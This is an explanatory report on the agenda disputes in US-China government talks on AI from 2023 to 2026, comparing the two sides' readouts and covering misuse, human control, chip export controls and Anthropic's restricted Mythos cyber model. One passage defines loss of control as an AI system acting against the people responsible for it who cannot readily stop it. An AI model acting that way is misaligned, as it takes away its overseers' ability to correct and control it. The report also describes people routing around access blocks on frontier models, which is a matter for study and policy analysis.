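# What US-China talks on AI should cover: misuse, human control or the economy

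## The meetings so far and the subjects in dispute

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest AI systems, and since November 2023 their leaders have agreed several times that their governments should talk to each other about the technology. They have not agreed on which subjects the talks should cover, and the dispute has continued through a change of American president. American officials have mostly wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI and the technical work of making it safe. Chinese officials have wanted a wider conversation that includes human control over AI, its economic development and the American rules that keep advanced chips out of China.

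Diplomats distinguish official talks, or track one, in which participants represent their governments, from unofficial talks, or track two, in which academics, former officials or company staff meet but cannot commit anyone to anything. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI since 2019. Official talks have been rarer. After a closed meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. Outsiders know about most official meetings only from these readouts and from what officials later told reporters.

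### From Woodside to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Officials from the two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss only AI, and issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

After that, official contacts lapsed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI policy, describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety that began after Geneva. The Lima meeting fell within those two years, so the freeze is better understood as applying to working sessions between officials.

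During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks among the trip's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks. They did not start in that time, and by 22 July the date had moved to September, according to five people cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026).

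On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where their delegations discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussion as part of a round of consultations on economic and trade issues, so it was not a separate AI meeting.

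Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. By its end, on 25 September, the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an incident channel, a direct line on which either can warn the other of a serious AI incident. The American name for the arrangement is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability, but here it is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

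Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

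### Whether the new dialogue has met

In September both governments promised a further exchange. The White House wrote that it would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts. No public record shows that a dedicated session of the dialogue took place by the end of November.

Officials' comments beforehand were not encouraging. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would happen and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, without naming it. The reply appears in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue mechanism take place?"), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco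 Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level". He said each side had heard the other's perspective but there was nothing to announce, and called the matter "a work in progress". Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) gives his remarks at length.

The two governments may count Shenzhen itself as the promised exchange. Shortly before the summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's plans for a dialogue there in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up the incident channel. If that dialogue was the leaders' own meeting, the governments kept their promise only minimally, since the two presidents spent part of their time on AI and also had trade and much else to discuss. If officials met separately, nobody has said so publicly.

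The wording of the promise allows this. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies they had already counted one, presumably the AI portion of the trade consultations in New York. By that standard, almost any conversation between senior officials would qualify. A stricter standard would count only meetings held solely to discuss AI. The last such meeting on the public record was in Geneva in May 2024.

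### Four groups of subjects

The subjects proposed by either side or by experts fall into four groups: misuse, human control, economic uses and effects, and restrictions on technology.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose, as when a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Bessent gave the clearest example in May, when the stated aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, meaning people or groups that act for no government. These are mainly frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Misuse is harder to prevent with open-weight models because anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds), run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer can neither withdraw the model nor see what people do with it. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, listed open-source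 risks among the subjects awaiting the September talks.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The phrase covers at least two problems. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Another is delegation, in which a commander hands a decision to a machine that then works exactly as designed. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen are about delegation. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese foreign policy think tank, was worried about loss of control when it warned in May of knock-on security problems in nuclear, biological, financial and other domains.

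Economic uses and effects include how AI changes employment and how the two countries might use it together. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed that they discuss jobs, climate change and public health as well as AI's dangers. The Chinese government has not ruled this out. Its foreign ministry paired "development" with "governance" when it confirmed the Beijing agreement, and in late September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

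The two governments' most concrete complaints against each other concern restrictions on technology. China objects to US export controls on advanced AI chips, which forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened these controls again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington, in turn, objects to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese rivals, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Beijing had already rejected the accusation two weeks before the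 Washington summit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The boundaries between these groups are also disputed. An American official may see a freely downloadable model as helping hackers, while a Chinese official may see it as an industrial product that Washington wants to suppress. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the talks to focus on high-risk issues such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but warns that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

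Chinese experts do not all want a broad agenda either. Xiao Qian, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Sun, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics on which interests overlap: methods of safety evaluation, rehearsals for AI-related emergencies, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Bessent described a similar agenda before Shenzhen. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, which collects the Chinese experts' opinions, notes that they are not government policy but help shape the debate inside China.

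### Why scope matters

Who should attend depends on the subjects chosen. Talks on misuse need security officials and engineers who know how to test a model. Defence ministries handle nuclear command, and the Commerce Department handles US chip licences. In New York the principals were a treasury secretary and a vice premier with an economic portfolio, meeting during trade consultations. They could agree that a communication channel would be useful, but were less equipped to work out how two rival governments might compare tests of a model's hacking ability without giving away secrets. In October Mao referred the reporter to another department, which suggests that the Chinese foreign ministry may not be running the dialogue.

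Scope also limits what the two sides can offer each other. If they discuss only dangers that threaten both of them, they can exchange much the same things, such as warnings and test methods. If chips are also on the agenda, Beijing can ask for licences in return for help with safety. Negotiators call this issue linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Linkage can give a reluctant government a reason to attend, but it also allows a quarrel over chip sales to delay a warning system that both governments want. Treasury Secretary Bessent, at least, has tried to keep the subjects apart. In the interview after Shenzhen, he insisted that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and he also defended the new limits on Chinese access to chips.

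People who expect different things from the talks will judge them differently. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. For them, a session could succeed without an agreement if the Americans learned something, although Chinese negotiators who read that argument might reasonably share less. The analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

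Talks on misuse would be judged by whether fewer dangerous capabilities reach criminals and terrorists, a much harder test whose result might take years to appear. Progress on human control is easier to show, because two presidents can endorse a principle at a single meeting. The Lima meeting produced such a principle and, by Bessent's account, so did the Shenzhen meeting. Neither principle required officials from the two countries to meet again and work out what it would mean in practice.

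## Comparing the two governments' accounts of the talks

The two governments described each meeting separately, and the differences between their accounts are good evidence of what each wants the talks to cover. If a subject appears in both accounts of a meeting, the governments probably discussed it and don't mind the public knowing. When only one government reports a subject, it has some reason to draw attention to it, and the other may have a reason not to.

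Comparisons also depend on the kind of document. A readout summarises a conversation, while a fact sheet, which the White House published after both the Beijing and Washington summits, lists results. An official answering questions on television may go further than either, in words that nobody else in the government has approved. Geneva is the only one of the four main meetings for which the two governments' accounts are the same kind of document.

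### What each government published

On 15 May 2024, the day after the Geneva meeting, both governments issued short summaries. The American one came from Adrienne Watson, spokesperson for the White House National Security Council. The Chinese one was a social media post by the foreign ministry's department for North America. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) quotes both.

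The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, dated 17 May, does not mention AI. The American wording comes from an interview that Treasury Secretary Bessent recorded with CNBC during the summit, reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who confirmed the agreement on 19 May spoke of AI in terms of human progress and common welfare.

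The Chinese government published its account first. Xinhua's text on the White House talks was online by the evening of 24 September, Washington time, and Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump") carries it in full. Stan (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's English version in *‘Always under human control’* and notes that the White House had published no readout by the next morning. The American fact sheet followed late that night, and Stan (2026) gives its wording in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

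The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting are the least detailed. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that phrase and the Chinese account of the meeting.

| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Concern over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC"; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | A "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure"; AI offers opportunities but "also poses risks" | Keaten and Chan |
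| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models | Development and governance of AI, for human progress and common welfare | Lawder (American); Xinhua (Chinese) |
| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for SI incidents | Joint prevention of AI's "misuse and abuse"; AI to stay "under human control" | Stan (American); Stan (Chinese) |
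| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", without details | AI "always under human control" | Thorbecke |

### Complaints in Geneva, an omission in Beijing

SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* reports the agenda each side announced before the Geneva meeting. Biden administration officials, speaking anonymously, said they planned to focus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and to explain how the United States was handling risks at home, through voluntary commitments by leading companies and required safety tests. The Chinese foreign ministry, through Xinhua, listed AI's technological risks and global governance as its topics.

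Neither agenda included a complaint about the other country, but each government put one in its summary afterwards. Watson did not explain what misuse by China she meant. Keaten and Chan add background on Chinese digital surveillance and some American lawmakers' fears about faked videos, but this was not part of her statement. The Chinese complaint is easier to interpret, since Beijing had already protested against the export controls on chips and Biden had signed an order in August 2023 restricting American investment in Chinese AI.

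The announced scope was a poor guide to what the delegations raised, or at least to what they wanted people at home to know they had raised. In their summaries, the two governments also agreed on a good deal, including that the exchange had been constructive. The complaints alone would make the meeting seem worse than either government claimed.

The evidence from Beijing is harder to interpret because the White House left AI out of its own list of results. Its May fact sheet listed 200 Boeing aircraft, poultry imports and supplies of yttrium, a rare earth metal, but not the dialogue that Bessent had rated highly. The White House may have omitted AI because the fact sheet, according to its title, was about benefits for American workers, farmers and industry, which talks about AI would not obviously provide. Another explanation is that there was little to list. When Bessent spoke to CNBC on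 14 May, the delegations were still discussing guardrails and had yet to set up the planned protocol on non-state actors. The fact sheet does not favour either explanation. The White House was not advertising the dialogue in May but had started doing so by September.

Bessent also said in the CNBC interview that China was interested in guardrails because the United States led in AI, and he called keeping that lead "of utmost importance," according to Lawder. The Chinese foreign ministry presented the same agreement as a joint effort by two major powers for everyone's good. If Bessent was right, Washington could expect to set most of the agenda. Chinese officials have never publicly accepted Bessent's explanation, and Xi told Trump in September that both countries have strong AI capabilities.

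### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The two governments' accounts are most similar in September. The White House wrote that the new dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". In the Chinese readout, Xi says the two sides can exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits". Since the Chinese text came out more than a day before the American one, officials had probably agreed on the phrase beforehand. "Benefits" could cover medicine, jobs or trade, so the United States has accepted, at least on paper, a wider scope than the misuse Bessent talked about in May.

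The two accounts differ over whether the dialogue is new. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" it, while Xi spoke of continuing one. The American wording credits Trump with starting the dialogue. If it is a continuation, Beijing can count earlier contacts, perhaps including those under Biden, as part of it and treat the subjects raised in them as still open.

China's complaint about restrictions is milder than it was in Geneva two years earlier, when its foreign ministry protested openly. According to the ministry's English readout, Xi told Trump that the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He probably had chip controls in mind, though the readout does not mention them. The softer language may reflect the politeness expected during a state visit more than a change of policy.

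The Chinese readout's account of Trump's remarks is harder to assess. Hours before the talks, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." In the readout, he tells Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity and that their countries should strengthen cooperation on it. A president might well post one thing and say the other in private, but the White House had issued no readout, so outsiders have only Beijing's summary of what Trump told Xi. Trump's claim about China's position also looks doubtful, because Xi said publicly that day that the two countries had a responsibility to "manage AI for good", according to The Business Times.

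The leaders talked in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes. The Xinhua text has three sentences on what Xi said about AI and one on Trump's reply, as well as passages on trade, Taiwan, the Middle East, Ukraine and the Korean peninsula. It is a reasonable guide to what Beijing wanted people to remember, but readers cannot tell from it whether Xi brought up chips, whether Trump objected to the language on human control, or how many of the 90 minutes the leaders spent on AI.

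The Chinese account of the New York consultations four days earlier leaves out details that American sources report. Published by China Daily, it has four sentences, and only the last is about AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel, according to Berkowitz, and the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. China may have been unwilling to publicise an American proposal before the presidents had approved it. However, the article's headline is entirely about AI, which suggests that someone in Chinese state media considered it the main news.

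### Artificial intelligence or "super intelligence"

The White House reported in September that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence, but there is little sign of this in the Chinese accounts. The Xinhua text uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, six times and never uses 超级智能, the term for super intelligence. It uses the ordinary term even for Trump's remarks, although he had written "Super Intelligence (SI)" in his post that day. In the foreign ministry's English version, Trump talks about "AI".

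This does not disprove the White House's claim, because the Chinese text predates the fact sheet and covers only one meeting. The presidents may have settled on the name later in the visit. Later Chinese-language coverage is better evidence. In October, 华尔街见闻 still called the arrangement an AI dialogue mechanism in its headline on the foreign ministry's reply. In November, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in consultations with China during APEC") put the American term in quotation marks, then used "AI" for the risks to be managed. These are news outlets, not government bodies, but if Xi had adopted the new name, Chinese editors would probably have dropped the quotation marks.

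The disagreement could affect what the talks are expected to cover. Anyone who took the name in the researchers' sense would expect talks about future systems that might escape control, not about criminals using today's models. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief market-news item from BigGo Finance, reports Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into a definition. The item is weak evidence for anything said in private, but if the report is accurate, the two men may have been interested in different things.

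Translation adds a further difficulty, since reports of Trump's remarks after Shenzhen differ on what he and Xi had agreed to make. BigGo Finance gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and Thorbecke as "joint guardrails". A Chinese-language report from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), refers to joint safety "measures" in its headline but safety "rules" in the quotation underneath. An English-speaking reader would expect rules to bind somebody, whereas guardrails might be no more than a shared intention. The difference is significant because Trump had just rejected global regulation of AI, and the English wording is safer to rely on.

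### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American statement of the dialogue's purpose nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. He was speaking at a gala dinner in New York held by the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes ties between the two countries. He said the dialogue had two general purposes, to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times quotes his prepared remarks, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released.

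He expected the two sides to exchange best practices on evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also expected them to set up the direct channel for serious incidents involving either country's models.

This programme is modest, because exchanging best practices requires each side to explain what it does but not to change it. Bessent also said he "expected" the exchange, which is weaker than saying China had agreed to it. But the list is much more specific than the September fact sheet, and officials could at least use it to decide which experts to invite.

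Neither report of the speech mentions non-state actors, who had been the main concern in May. "Shared risks" may include them, or Bessent may have thought testing a more practical place to start, since a government has to know what a model can do before it can decide who shouldn't have access to it. The reports also don't mention using AI together for economic ends, although the fact sheet refers to "benefits". Bessent did leave room to add more risks to the agenda, saying that as SI advances there will be a need for "new areas of risk management".

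China's ambassador, Xie Feng, was in his audience that evening and also spoke. Xie said cooperation should be the main theme of the relationship, and named trade, science and technology, and cultural exchange as areas where the countries could do more together. In ifeng's account, he did not single out AI. Bessent was also polite, but he warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

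He had spoken rather differently to other audiences. In June he described the biggest risk on AI as China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September, about two weeks before Xi's state visit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). These statements do not contradict the November speech, because a government can want both to win a race and to have a telephone line to its rival. But they make it hard to tell how much weight the administration gives the dialogue, and a Chinese official preparing for it would certainly have read all three remarks.

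### What officials wanted on the agenda

Some evidence of what each side wanted predates the meetings. On 7 September, Reuters cited two people briefed on the planning who said that Washington and Beijing were preparing for AI talks in mid-September. One of them said the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Deccan Chronicle carried the report as *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

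A White House official told Reuters that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September. AI did come up during the New York trade consultations, so the sources and the official were both at least partly right.

The proposal fits the administration's other positions. If companies watch for attacks and tell each other about them, neither government has to write new regulations, which Trump has firmly opposed. It also covers only one kind of misuse, which is much narrower than "risks and benefits". The account comes from one anonymous person, so it deserves some caution, and the idea does not appear in the reports of Bessent's November speech.

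Chinese officials have disclosed less about what they wanted in 2026. On 24 July a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Trump's reported expectation that the two leaders would discuss AI. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, replied that diplomacy between heads of state gives the relationship irreplaceable strategic guidance, and that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, but he did not name any subjects for the talks. The exchange is in Sina's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026) ("Foreign ministry: willing to carry out the two presidents' important consensus on AI").

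In 2024 the same ministry named technological risks and global governance as topics in advance. Its silence in 2026 may mean that Chinese officials had not settled on an agenda, or that they did not want to speak before Xi did. Either way, the best evidence of Chinese preferences is Xi's own language about human control, which he used in public in September and which appears again in the Chinese account of Shenzhen.

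### Where the two sides have moved since 2024

The biggest change concerns misuse. In Geneva, American officials used the word to accuse China. By September 2026, Xi was proposing that the two countries prevent misuse together, and American statements about the dialogue no longer named China as an offender. But the two governments may mean different things by the word. The Chinese phrase, 滥用恶用, combines a term for excessive or improper use with one for malicious use, and Xi did not specify whose use he meant. In May, Bessent was concerned about people outside any government, and addressing that concern would mean controlling who can get hold of a powerful model. Xi's wording could also cover misuse by states, including the United States.

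American officials have moved towards China on human control. The parts of Watson's statement after Geneva that the Associated Press quoted did not use the phrase, but six months later Biden accepted the principle for nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Bessent made human judgment one of the dialogue's two topics for exchange. Ten days later he reported the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, according to AsiaOne. He may have chosen "judgment" over "control" deliberately. The word better describes a commander deciding whether to fire than an engineer trying to stop a model that has begun to act on its own.

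The American position on testing has been fairly steady, and testing is one of the few subjects that stayed on the American agenda after the change of administration. Biden's officials went to Geneva to explain how American companies tested their products, and Bessent wanted to compare methods for much the same kind of testing.

The two governments have moved apart on global governance. After Geneva, Watson said the United States wanted to continue building "global consensus" on safe AI. China disagreed about the forum, wanting the United Nations to lead, but both governments accepted that other countries should take part. The Trump administration rejects global governance altogether. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed dialogue with China in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan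 reports. If the Chinese foreign ministry again proposed the agenda it announced for Geneva, Washington would probably refuse half of it.

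## Deciding whether misuse belongs on the agenda

American and Chinese statements overlap more on misuse than on most other subjects. In May Bessent wanted to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should "prevent abuses and malicious use", and the conference chair's statement called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks that abuse AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) cites both sides and concludes that misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

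Yet the sentence each government used to announce the dialogue in September, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, refers only to "risks and benefits". Officials may have wanted a broad phrase, but "misuse" is also an awkward word for an agreed text, because people in both countries use it for three different complaints and the governments agree on only one.

### Three meanings of misuse

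Both governments object to misuse of AI by third parties, such as criminals and terrorists. Neither gains when a gang shuts down a hospital, and neither can prevent it alone. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that people can use a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

Another complaint, which American officials made in Geneva, is about how the other government uses AI. China's security minister has made a similar one, saying that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Surveillance, military uses and state disinformation also fall into this category. A government is unlikely to accept limits on its own spies and soldiers in a forum set up to exchange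 best practices, and it may not admit that there is anything to limit. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Beijing routinely denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

The remaining complaint is about one country's citizens using the other country's models. In September Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to look for unknown flaws in software. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, Martin reports. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that at about the same time Anthropic alleged that users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered surveillance data and weapons plans into Claude. Chinese use of foreign models also worries Beijing, whose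 security minister warned that Chinese users who give sensitive information to foreign AI products are sending it overseas.

The students' case shows how hard it is to keep these complaints apart. No one has said they acted for a government, so police in the two countries could in principle have treated the case as ordinary crime. But two weeks before a summit, an American company published the finding alongside allegations about the Chinese military. Chinese officials could easily have taken it as one more accusation against China.

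### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Cyberattacks became a matter for the two presidents largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

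Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). None of the participants was Chinese.

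MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the April announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. By then, Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. He was also the official negotiating trade with China, which may help explain why the American proposal in May focused so narrowly on who could get powerful models.

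Anthropic's announcement gives no reason for leaving Chinese institutions out, but its wording strongly hints at one. It names China among the states behind cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and calls for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the company had already blocked its services to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, citing American national security. Including Chinese institutions would also be difficult in practice, because a model that finds flaws for a bank to repair will also find flaws for an intelligence service to exploit. Anthropic could not be sure whether a Chinese partner was repairing flaws or exploiting them.

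At a closed, unofficial meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to the AI model Mythos, and they refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to the New York Times report summarised in Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. The think tank may have wanted to protect Chinese systems, but the American officials evidently did not assume so.

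The US government then imposed restrictions of its own. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later an export control order restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for all users. MacCarthy and Schonander write that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes such reversals partly to anxiety about China's access and partly to uncertainty about what the technology can do.

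Chinese commentators had at first discussed Mythos mainly as a technical challenge. In an April article for the state-run Global Times, *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案* ("World on edge over AI bug-hunting, China offers a new approach"), 马 called Mythos a double-edged sword and described China as one of the countries that suffer most from cyberattacks. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, compared it to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and wanted China to develop an equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*.

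By August, officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar American models as possible offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic refused China access even for ordinary purposes, according to a Bloomberg report carried by InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) ("China increasingly worried about the Mythos AI model ahead of the Trump-Xi summit"). Their concern is understandable, because if American and allied companies repair their software with a tool that Chinese companies cannot use, any flaws that remain in Chinese systems are easier for others to find.

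### Chen Yixin's counter-charge

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, made this concern public on 13 September, eleven days before Xi's talks at the White House. In the journal of China's internet regulator, he cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find many flaws quickly and complete complex hacking tasks with much less skill and money. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. ChinaTechNews summarises him as saying that "certain countries" can use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

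That summary is blunter than the passages Martin quotes. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own offensive operations. China Daily named neither model in the English account it published three days later, perhaps because Xi's state visit was a week away.

The charge's account of what the models can do is close to American opinion. In FT中文网's *China’s own Mythos is coming*, a former National Security Council official described the models of April 2026 as the most capable cyberweapons yet built. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, had warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Chen and the former official disagree about what to do. The official wants Washington to block Chinese access to the most advanced technology, while Chen listed such restrictions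 among the dangers facing China.

Another difficulty is that the first risk on Chen's list is to China's political security, from "hostile forces" and individuals "with ulterior motives" who use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. Many of these people would not be working for any government, so they would count as non-state actors under any ordinary definition. If Chinese negotiators wanted the talks to cover them, American officials would be helping to suppress political speech, possibly including that of Chinese dissidents living in the United States. The agreement about third parties therefore depends on both governments taking the term to mean terrorists and criminals, not critics of the Communist Party.

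### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

Even if the two governments agreed to focus on misuse by terrorists and criminals, keeping powerful models away from these groups would take a lot of work, most of it by companies.

Singer recommends that the dialogue start with testing models before release for their potential to help with serious harm, because these tests are immature in both countries and mostly lack common standards. A model's known abilities can also change after release, as its developer updates it and users discover new ones. The two countries have some work to compare, since Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has tested for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. Singer would keep some knowledge out of the exchange, including specialised biological information that could increase the danger and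 methods for getting a model to disclose sensitive data.

Testing a model accomplishes little if someone can then steal it. The trained parameters, or weights, are computer files, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's knowledge. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the two governments define red lines on model theft, among other things. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of talks can reasonably achieve. American companies that fear Chinese espionage would also be reluctant to let anyone describe their defences to Chinese officials.

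The developer must next decide who may use the model and in what form. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen organisations and later sold the public a version with blocks on sensitive questions. These blocks are hard to design because an engineer repairing a system and a criminal breaking into it may ask for the same thing. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release of a model with Mythos's abilities.

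A company that gives some users fewer blocks than others must also check who they are. In October Anthropic introduced a three-tier verification programme, in which security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work. These checks are weaker when people reach a model through someone else's service. ChinaTechNews reports that in September Anthropic accused some Chinese labs of routing users to Claude, although Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies the year before.

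### The dispute over open-weight models

Most of these measures don't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and use them without an account that a company could check. The developer can still test the model before release, but if the results are alarming, the only reliable response is to withhold the weights.

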